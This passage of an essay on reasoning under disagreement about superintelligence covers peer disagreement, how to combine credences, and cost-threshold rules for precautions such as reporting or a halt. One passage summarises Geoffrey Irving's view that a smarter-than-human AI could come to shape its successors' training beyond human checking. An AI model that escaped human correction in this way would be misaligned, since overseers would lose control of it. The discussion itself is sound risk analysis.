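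The most important condition is the shared prior. A believer who starts at 50% and a sceptic who starts at 1% can share all their evidence and still disagree. Theorists dispute whether such differences in priors are rational. One objection is that if John's prior differs from Mary's only because he read different books at twenty, and his choice of books had nothing to do with the truth, he has little reason to prefer his own.

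Cowen and Hanson think most disagreements persist because each person assumes, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest because people criticise this kind of self-flattery in others. They don't accuse people of lying, since people usually don't notice that they are breaking their own standard.

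Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare the exceptions must be. If one in 10,000 people sought only the truth and had no such bias, and two billion people each had 100 long conversations, about 1,000 pairs should have stopped disagreeing in this way. They know of no such pairs, apart from possible cases in cults and among fans, but they haven't searched systematically and admit that doing so would be difficult.

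Their charge also fits some disputes about superintelligence better than others. The views of history that divided the two sides in the 2023 study don't flatter the people who hold them. The charge should worry someone more if they dismiss the other side mainly for not thinking clearly.

### Equal weight

Philosophers usually ask what you should do when you disagree with an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as you are. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who often work out shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. When their answers have differed, the two have been right equally often. One evening one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

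Adam Elga (2006) defends this "equal weight view" in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Suppose you and a peer judge a long series of horse races, and whenever you disagree you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, and you would conclude that you were the better judge without learning who won any of the races. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that you should have been only 50% confident each time.

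There are exceptions. If you calculate a share of $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you can favour your own answer, because answers that strike you as insane are usually wrong. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such disagreements, your confidence in your answer should return to 50%. Believers and sceptics who find each other's views ridiculous may be in this position.

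The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgement about almost every controversial subject. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as peers on such subjects. Two friends who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these, and they have no neutral way to tell whose judgement is better. Similarly, a believer in superintelligence may think a sceptic is wrong about what language models understand, what benchmarks measure and whether *r* is above 1.

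This reply is a weaker defence of confidence about AI than about abortion, because events settle many of the related questions about AI within a year or two. Forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue provide some neutral evidence of who judges AI well. A believer or sceptic whose opponents have made better forecasts can't fairly dismiss them as poor judges of AI.

### Kelly's reply

Thomas Kelly (2011) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study evidence that supports a credence of 30%, but both misread it, and one arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. If they split the difference and settle on 80%, that credence is reasonable under the equal weight view, even though it is only the average of two mistakes.

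In Kelly's alternative, the "total evidence view", a person should count both the original evidence and the fact that others have interpreted it differently. If one peer correctly judges that the evidence supports 20% and the other wrongly says 80%, both should adjust their estimates, including the one who was right, but they shouldn't both end up at 50%. Kelly imagines a mathematician whose proof is sound but whose colleagues each check it independently and reject it. The mathematician should become less confident, because careful people sometimes make mistakes they can't see.

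On Kelly's view, how far someone should move depends on how strong the original evidence is. One colleague's doubts should change a rough estimate much more than a proof. The evidence on how fast AI will improve, including METR's assessment of Anthropic and the estimates of *r*, is much closer to a rough estimate, so Kelly's view also implies that people should move a good deal on dates.

Kelly's advice is hard to follow, because people on both sides usually think they have read the evidence correctly. This difficulty matters less for someone who has read only headlines. They have almost no original evidence to weigh, so Kelly and Elga would give them nearly the same advice.

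### Lewis against Yudkowsky

Rationalists had their own version of this dispute in late 2017. Lewis argued that in nearly all cases, people should base their credences mainly on what their peers and superiors think, and give their own impression no more weight than that of any one peer.

In his best argument, Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is equally good at identifying trees, gives 40%. Oliver, an outsider, knows nothing about trees but knows that Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying them, so he should say 60%. Over thousands of trees, he would be more accurate this way than by always siding with one of them. Adam has no better reason than Oliver does to favour Adam's estimate. If Adam gives extra weight to the shape of the leaves, he counts it twice, because his 80% already reflects it.

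Lewis also asks people who dismiss experts as biased, "How are you better?" Showing that economists forecast badly doesn't give someone who forecasts worse a reason to trust their own judgment instead.

Lewis recommends keeping two credences, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered". A researcher whose own analysis gives superintelligence a 95% chance might settle on 70% after allowing for colleagues' doubts. This hedge doesn't come from doubt about any particular step of the analysis. Lewis thinks people should usually publish their "by my lights" credence, because anyone who combines credences that already include one another will count some opinions twice. Few people who give probabilities for superintelligence say which kind they mean.

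Yudkowsky took the other side in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he discusses people who criticised the Bank of Japan's monetary policy. A modest person would look for reasons why the bank might be right, such as Japan's ageing population or its huge government debt. Yudkowsky would ask whether anyone able to correct a mistake would gain by doing so. Traders can profit by correcting a wrong share price, so such errors rarely last, but officials who set a bad policy may lose nothing by keeping it.

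This is a strong argument against deferring automatically to academics about AI. Some researchers said in the 2025 interviews that academics risk ridicule for discussing an intelligence explosion. If so, most could remain sceptical even if the evidence no longer supported scepticism. But the same reasoning is also an argument against deferring to AI companies, whose staff benefit when investors expect extraordinary progress.

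Yudkowsky's position is easy to misuse, because almost every crank can explain why the experts are wrong. Lewis looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and judged that they were right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. The review *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agrees that outsiders can sometimes see what experts miss, but finds this fairly obvious; the difficulty is knowing when they have. Yudkowsky admits in *Living in an Inadequate World* that he has both overestimated and underestimated American doctors.

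A different weakness of Lewis's position is that someone has to choose the experts. In the early 1940s, most specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but physicists on the Manhattan Project knew it could. An outsider who wanted to defer to the right group needed some knowledge of the subject to see that the question was about physics.

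Modesty also seems to undermine itself. Brian Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone accepts the equal weight view, so people who hold it should become less confident in it. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, philosophers have responded largely negatively to such views. Lewis makes an exception for modesty itself, which he concedes is inelegant. Christensen told 3:16 AM that he was probably "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

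### Who are the peers?

Superintelligence has no group of experts equivalent to the Manhattan Project's physicists. At least five groups have relevant knowledge, but each has a weakness that the others only partly share.

| Group | What its members know best | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How current methods work and where they fail | Few have practice in forecasting, and the wording of a question can shift their dates by decades |
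| Staff at leading AI companies | Unreleased models and internal results | They chose to work there, and many own shares |
| Superforecasters | How often dramatic predictions fail | They badly underestimated AI progress after 2022 |
| Economists | How bottlenecks and slow adoption held back earlier technologies | Earlier technologies couldn't do research |
| People who have studied superintelligence longest | The detailed arguments and objections | Many took up the subject because they already found the arguments convincing |

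Each of these groups may be the best authority on part of the question, though none is on the whole of it. Lewis suggests that people can work out for themselves which considerations matter and then defer to specialists on each one. In his example, astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it. A reader could similarly rely on company staff for how much research AI now does, and on economists for how much the remaining human work would slow progress. The reader would still have to combine the answers, and could leave out an important consideration.

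Lewis also suggests looking at who changes their mind when two groups discuss their disagreement. Explosives experts who talked to the physicists would presumably have come to agree with them. Since 2025, superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI's impact by more than the experts on the same panel have, and several prominent people moved to shorter timelines after METR's report. This favours the groups that expected rapid progress, at least over the next few years, but is much weaker evidence about whether AI will become superintelligent.

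### A thousand people, one argument

Kelly warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction about language, while most Harvard-trained ones rejected it. The students had presumably learned their opinions from their teachers. Anyone who has already counted a teacher's opinion gains little by counting the students who adopted it.

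Many people who expect superintelligence learned the argument from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and many doubters rely on the same few critics. The effect on the evidence can be enormous. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two.

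People who repeat an argument add some evidence for it if they have checked it. If a hundred engineers each look for a flaw in the case for an intelligence explosion and find none, an obvious flaw is less likely. Their agreement doesn't rule out a false assumption that they all share.

The more people defer to earlier guesses, the more slowly a crowd may approach the truth. A reader's comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty* reports this result from unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own estimate with the average of earlier guesses. Under that rule, if everyone after the first person gives 80% weight to the earlier average, the first guess still makes up about 43% of the average after 100 guesses, compared with 1% without deference. An early and famous forecast of superintelligence could influence later ones in a similar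 way.

Self-selection is a separate reason to discount agreement among specialists. Suppose 10,000 students hear the case for superintelligence and 20% find it convincing. If 10% of the convinced students but only 1% of the others go on to specialise in the subject, there will be 200 believers and 80 doubters among the specialists. Believers will then make up about 71% of the field before any of them has learned anything more. If the case had convinced 40% of the students, the figure would be 87%. Even a large change in how many newcomers the argument persuades would therefore change the specialists' majority only modestly.

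Lewis has the same worry about philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God although most other philosophers don't. He gives their majority less weight but doesn't ignore it, since they know the arguments best. For superintelligence, it would help to know how many specialists became more or less confident after they entered the field, because who chose to enter can't explain that change.

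### Two ways to split the difference

Someone who decides to give two people equal weight still has to choose how to combine their credences. If one says 50% and the other 99%, the plain average is 74.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of their odds. The odds are 1 to 1 and 99 to 1, so their geometric mean is √(1 × 99), or about 9.95 to 1, which is a credence of about 91%. Both rules weight the two people equally, but the average leaves a 25.5% chance that the claim is false, while the geometric mean leaves about 9%.

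Averaging is right when one of the two people has the correct model and nobody can tell which. The right credence then has a 50% chance of being 50% and a 50% chance of being 99%, which averages to 74.5%. Ord and colleagues use a weighted average of this kind to account for the chance that an argument is flawed. Averaging also limits the influence of exaggerated confidence. If the confident person says 99.99% instead of 99%, the average rises only to 75%, while the geometric mean of the odds rises to 99%.

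Defenders of the geometric mean point out that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after combining their credences. Suppose both people see evidence that is four times as likely if superintelligence is coming. Their credences rise to 80% and about 99.7%, and the geometric mean of the new odds gives 97.5%. Applying the evidence to their original combined credence of 91% also gives 97.5%. With averaging, the result is about 90% if they update first and 92% if their credences are averaged first. But the geometric mean also has a serious flaw, because if a single person says 0%, the group's credence becomes 0%.

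Neither rule works when people have separate evidence, as in Finney's coin example. If two people started at 10% and independent evidence moved one to 50% and the other to 99%, their combined evidence would justify about 99.9%. Separate evidence is uncommon in arguments about superintelligence, where most people have read the same public material. Company staff with private results are the main exception.

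The choice of rule for combining credences hardly matters when they are all moderate, but it matters a great deal when some are near certainty. Erdil's 20% credence in an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a credence of 50% combine to 35% by averaging and 33% by the geometric mean of their odds. If 45 of 100 experts say 99% and the other 55 say 60%, the average is about 78%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives about 91%. The plain average is safer for claims of near-certainty unless the people making them have shown that what they call 99% likely happens about 99% of the time, and nobody has shown this on questions like superintelligence.

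### Advice for a beginner

A modest reader with no expertise would try to ignore how convincing any one book or podcast seemed. They would look for the range of informed opinion, give less weight to groups whose members share sources or selected themselves, and settle somewhere near the middle. That would put the chance of AGI before 2100 at about 80%, the median for both experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. For superintelligence they would have to guess, because nobody has asked such a panel whether it will ever exist. They could be nearly certain only if they had good reason to think most informed people were.

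Yudkowsky would have the same reader ask which groups have incentives to get the answer wrong, then form an opinion on some part of the question and test it, rather than trust their own judgement about everything. A translator or programmer, for instance, could predict what the next few AI models will be able to do in their own job, then compare the accuracy of their predictions with that of experts' forecasts. Someone who repeatedly did better would have reason to give their own judgement more weight, at least about near-term progress. A beginner has no such record yet, so even on this advice they have little reason to stray far from the views of people who do.

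## How much certainty does action need?

A beginner who follows either piece of advice will probably stay unsure about superintelligence. Most governments will probably stay unsure too, but they still have to decide what to do about it. Whether the difference between a credence of 20% and one of 90% matters depends on what people would have to give up for a precaution and how much harm it could prevent.

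For some decisions, it hardly matters whether someone gives AI a 5% or an 85% chance of causing extinction. Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that others could invest in. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias replies that the investment advice he got from such people was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia". People at both probabilities may expect AI to become enormously powerful, so they would buy shares in the companies that supply it. The risk of extinction doesn't change that choice, because no investment would matter if everyone died. The difference matters more to a government trying to prevent extinction.

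### The threshold rule

Suppose a disaster with probability *p* would cause a loss *L*, and a precaution that costs *C* would prevent it completely. On average, the precaution saves *p* × *L*. It is worth taking when this is more than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / *L*

The cost and the loss must be in the same units, such as money or lives. The table applies the rule to a loss of 100, for one person who gives the disaster a 20% chance and another who gives it 50%.

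| Cost | Threshold | Average gain at 20% | Average gain at 50% | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 15 | 45 | Both |
| 35 | 35% | −15 | 15 | Only the person at 50% |
| 60 | 60% | −40 | −10 | Neither |

Their disagreement affects the decision only when the precaution costs 35. If it costs 5 or 60, they don't need to settle the probability, because both figures lead to the same choice. Someone who put the probability at 90% would take the precaution in all three cases.

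The rule uses the probability of the loss, not the probability of superintelligence. Someone who is 90% sure of superintelligence, and thinks it would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, should put the chance of catastrophe at 4.5%. Someone who gives superintelligence only a 20% chance, but thinks it would cause a catastrophe half the time, should put it at 10%. The second person has more reason to take precautions, despite being less confident that superintelligence is coming. Precautions also rarely work perfectly, and one that prevents the catastrophe only a quarter of the time has a threshold four times as high as one that always works.

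### Reporting, preparation and a halt

The least burdensome serious proposal is to make AI companies report how far they have automated their own research. Chan and colleagues want governments and outside auditors to receive standard figures, such as the share of research that AI contributes and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures would help to estimate *r*, so reporting could narrow the disagreement as well as give warning. Companies would have to do some paperwork and give up some secrecy, but even someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 5% chance could reasonably support the proposal.

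Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that superintelligence is coming, also call transparency "unconditionally helpful" in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they complain that the US federal government had still done nothing concrete about transparency or auditing, though both camps wanted action.

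Preparing for a slowdown would have greater downsides. Chan and colleagues suggest developing ways to verify a treaty, pause particular research projects in data centres and respond to emergencies. The AI company employees who signed the July statement asked for similar tools. The main danger is abuse, since a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except its favourite. People whose estimate is 20% and people whose estimate is 50% should probably both accept these downsides if the law limits those powers well.

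A halt or a long delay would mean giving up far more. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Others want a global halt with no fixed end. Suppose a ten-year halt would halve the chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people. Suppose also that superintelligence would otherwise have prevented a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so the halt would lead to 60 million more deaths. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction without a halt above 1.5% should then support the halt.

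That threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the halt also created a 2% chance of an equally deadly disaster, perhaps through a war or a secret project, the threshold would rise to 5.5%. If it also cut the original risk by only a tenth instead of half, the threshold would be 27.5%, and the people who put the risk at 20% and 50% would disagree about halting. The numbers are invented, but whether a halt would work seems to matter at least as much as how likely the catastrophe is.

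Advocates differ in how much confidence they rely on. Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion may not happen, and that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, but they think the stakes justify preparing anyway. According to Axios, Kokotajlo argues that delay would give society more time to prepare and solve problems. Someone could accept that argument without being nearly certain of superintelligence.

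Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global halt, argue from high confidence about the danger but not about when dangerous AI will be developed. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that nobody knows and that people must be able to "act from a position of uncertainty". A halt doesn't require such high confidence in the danger. In the examples above, a 30% credence in extinction would be enough to justify one even on the least favourable assumptions. But to someone more confident, a halt can seem worthwhile even if it sacrifices more or works less well.

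### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people reason that because nobody knows what will happen with AI, everything will be fine. Scott Alexander calls this a fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He says people made the same mistake about AI timelines for years. They concluded that advanced AI must be far away because they didn't know when it would arrive, although their ignorance was just as consistent with it arriving soon.

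Alexander was replying to a 2023 essay by Cowen, which the Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He argued that nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would lead to, and that people who debate existential risk for long enough start to believe, wrongly, that they can predict the future. He thought they also become too pessimistic, because destruction is much easier to describe than the ways a complicated world might hold together.

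Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Not knowing what it would do would be no reason to conclude that it was harmless. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, wouldn't make the danger 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely. Precedents don't settle the matter either. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's account, more intelligent human species repeatedly wiped out their predecessors. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%.

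He is right that uncertainty doesn't make something safe. But he also says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%, which can't be right in general. Someone with no idea whether the aliens are hostile, friendly or indifferent can't give each possibility 50%, because the total would be 150%.

Cowen also had a better argument, which Alexander doesn't quote. He imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answered that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. Giving up AI would mean losing its benefits, including help with other existential risks, and might let China take the lead. If halting has its own probability *q* of an equally large disaster, a halt that removes the original risk is justified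 only when *p* − *q* is greater than *C* / *L*. With *q* at 10% and *C* / *L* at 5%, *p* must exceed 15%, rather than 5%, to justify a halt.

But Cowen's agnosticism counts against this argument too. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, he has little basis for expecting the good to "considerably outweigh the bad", as he does. A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* points out that radical uncertainty about safety should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic. Cowen does see some danger, since he has funded research on alignment, which aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

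### When precautions do harm

In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen summarized his view that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Narayanan and Kapoor have developed this objection in the most detail, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the estimates have no reliable method behind them. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If a government would take a precaution only when the risk was at least 1%, its decision would depend on which group it believed.

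Forecasters' records can't easily show whom to believe about extinction, because it is a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities can still help policymakers, partly because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Such tracking helps with near-term forecasts but doesn't solve the problem of judging forecasts of rare disasters.

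Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they demand stronger justification for measures that respond to predicted harms, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

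A precaution might increase the danger. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, many products would rely on the same models and share their flaws, and only those companies' researchers would have the access needed for safety research. If the policy made disaster more likely overall, no probability of disaster, however high, would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer measures that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

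They make a good case that a halt to AI development should require more evidence than reporting. Their case for leaving development unrestricted is weaker, because that choice also depends on the contested belief that the risk is low, and it exposes people to a risk they never agreed to take. A reader of the 2024 essay asked how they could doubt every forecast and still say that restrictions would probably increase the danger.

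### Evidence that comes too late

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of AI turning against people to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They think research could similarly help show whether the risk from AI is real.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses the number to convey that researchers haven't resolved the most basic debates, not as a precise estimate. He expects those debates to continue until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

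Evidence from today's models may not be enough, according to the summary of a 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. Irving expects a "phase shift" once models become more intelligent than people. Until then, people can usually judge a model's work and correct its mistakes. Afterwards, the models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. A safety method could therefore work on every model people can check, then fail on the first one they can't. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so a clear warning may never come.

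How much this matters depends on what someone already believes. Suppose a precaution costs 35 and would prevent a loss of 100. Decisive evidence has a 20% chance of appearing in time to use, and preparing in advance, at a cost of 2, raises that chance to 60%. The table gives the average total cost of each choice, including losses from any disaster.

| Choice | Credence of 20% | Credence of 50% |
|---|---|---|
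| Act now | 35 | 35 |
| Wait without preparing | 17.4 | 43.5 |
| Prepare, then wait | 14.2 | 32.5 |

If nobody prepares, the person at 50% should act now, because waiting is worthwhile for them only if the evidence has at least a 46% chance of coming in time. The person at 20% should still wait, because the precaution costs more than they expect to lose. Irving's argument therefore removes a reason for delay for people who are already above the threshold, but it doesn't lower the threshold.

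In this example, both people do best by preparing and then waiting. Chan and colleagues recommend much the same approach, with governments preparing in advance and activating those preparations as evidence emerges. But if preparing raised the chance of timely evidence only to 40%, the person at 50% should act immediately. The argument also can't show that a danger is likely. Evidence of an alien invasion might come too late as well, but governments don't spend much on preventing one.

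### Vague probabilities and unlimited losses

Using the threshold rule requires a probability, and many people can honestly give only a range. Someone who puts the chance of disaster between 10% and 60% should still take a precaution with a threshold of 5%, because the whole range is above it. If the threshold is 35%, they can't use the rule to decide, because it falls inside the range. They could look for a less burdensome precaution, or for one that works reasonably well whether the risk is high or low.

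A wide range can also lead people to use the wrong number. The threshold rule needs the mean, although Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but prefers to say that it is more likely than not to be below 3%. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, a decision-maker should still use about 10%, even though there is an even chance that the danger is tiny.

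The rule fails if a loss is infinite. Some people treat extinction as an infinite loss because it would prevent every future life. *C* / *L* is then zero, so any probability above zero would justify any finite cost, and Cromwell's rule forbids assigning a probability of zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

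The same reasoning can support the opposite policy. In a LessWrong post, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause would probably scare off investors and be hard to reverse. If extinction and a future without superintelligence both count as infinite losses, the rule can't compare them.

Giving the loss a finite value avoids this problem, but a large enough loss can still put the threshold for action below any probability people can estimate reliably. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. The right policy could easily depend on which risk is correct, and we can't determine that from any forecaster's track record.
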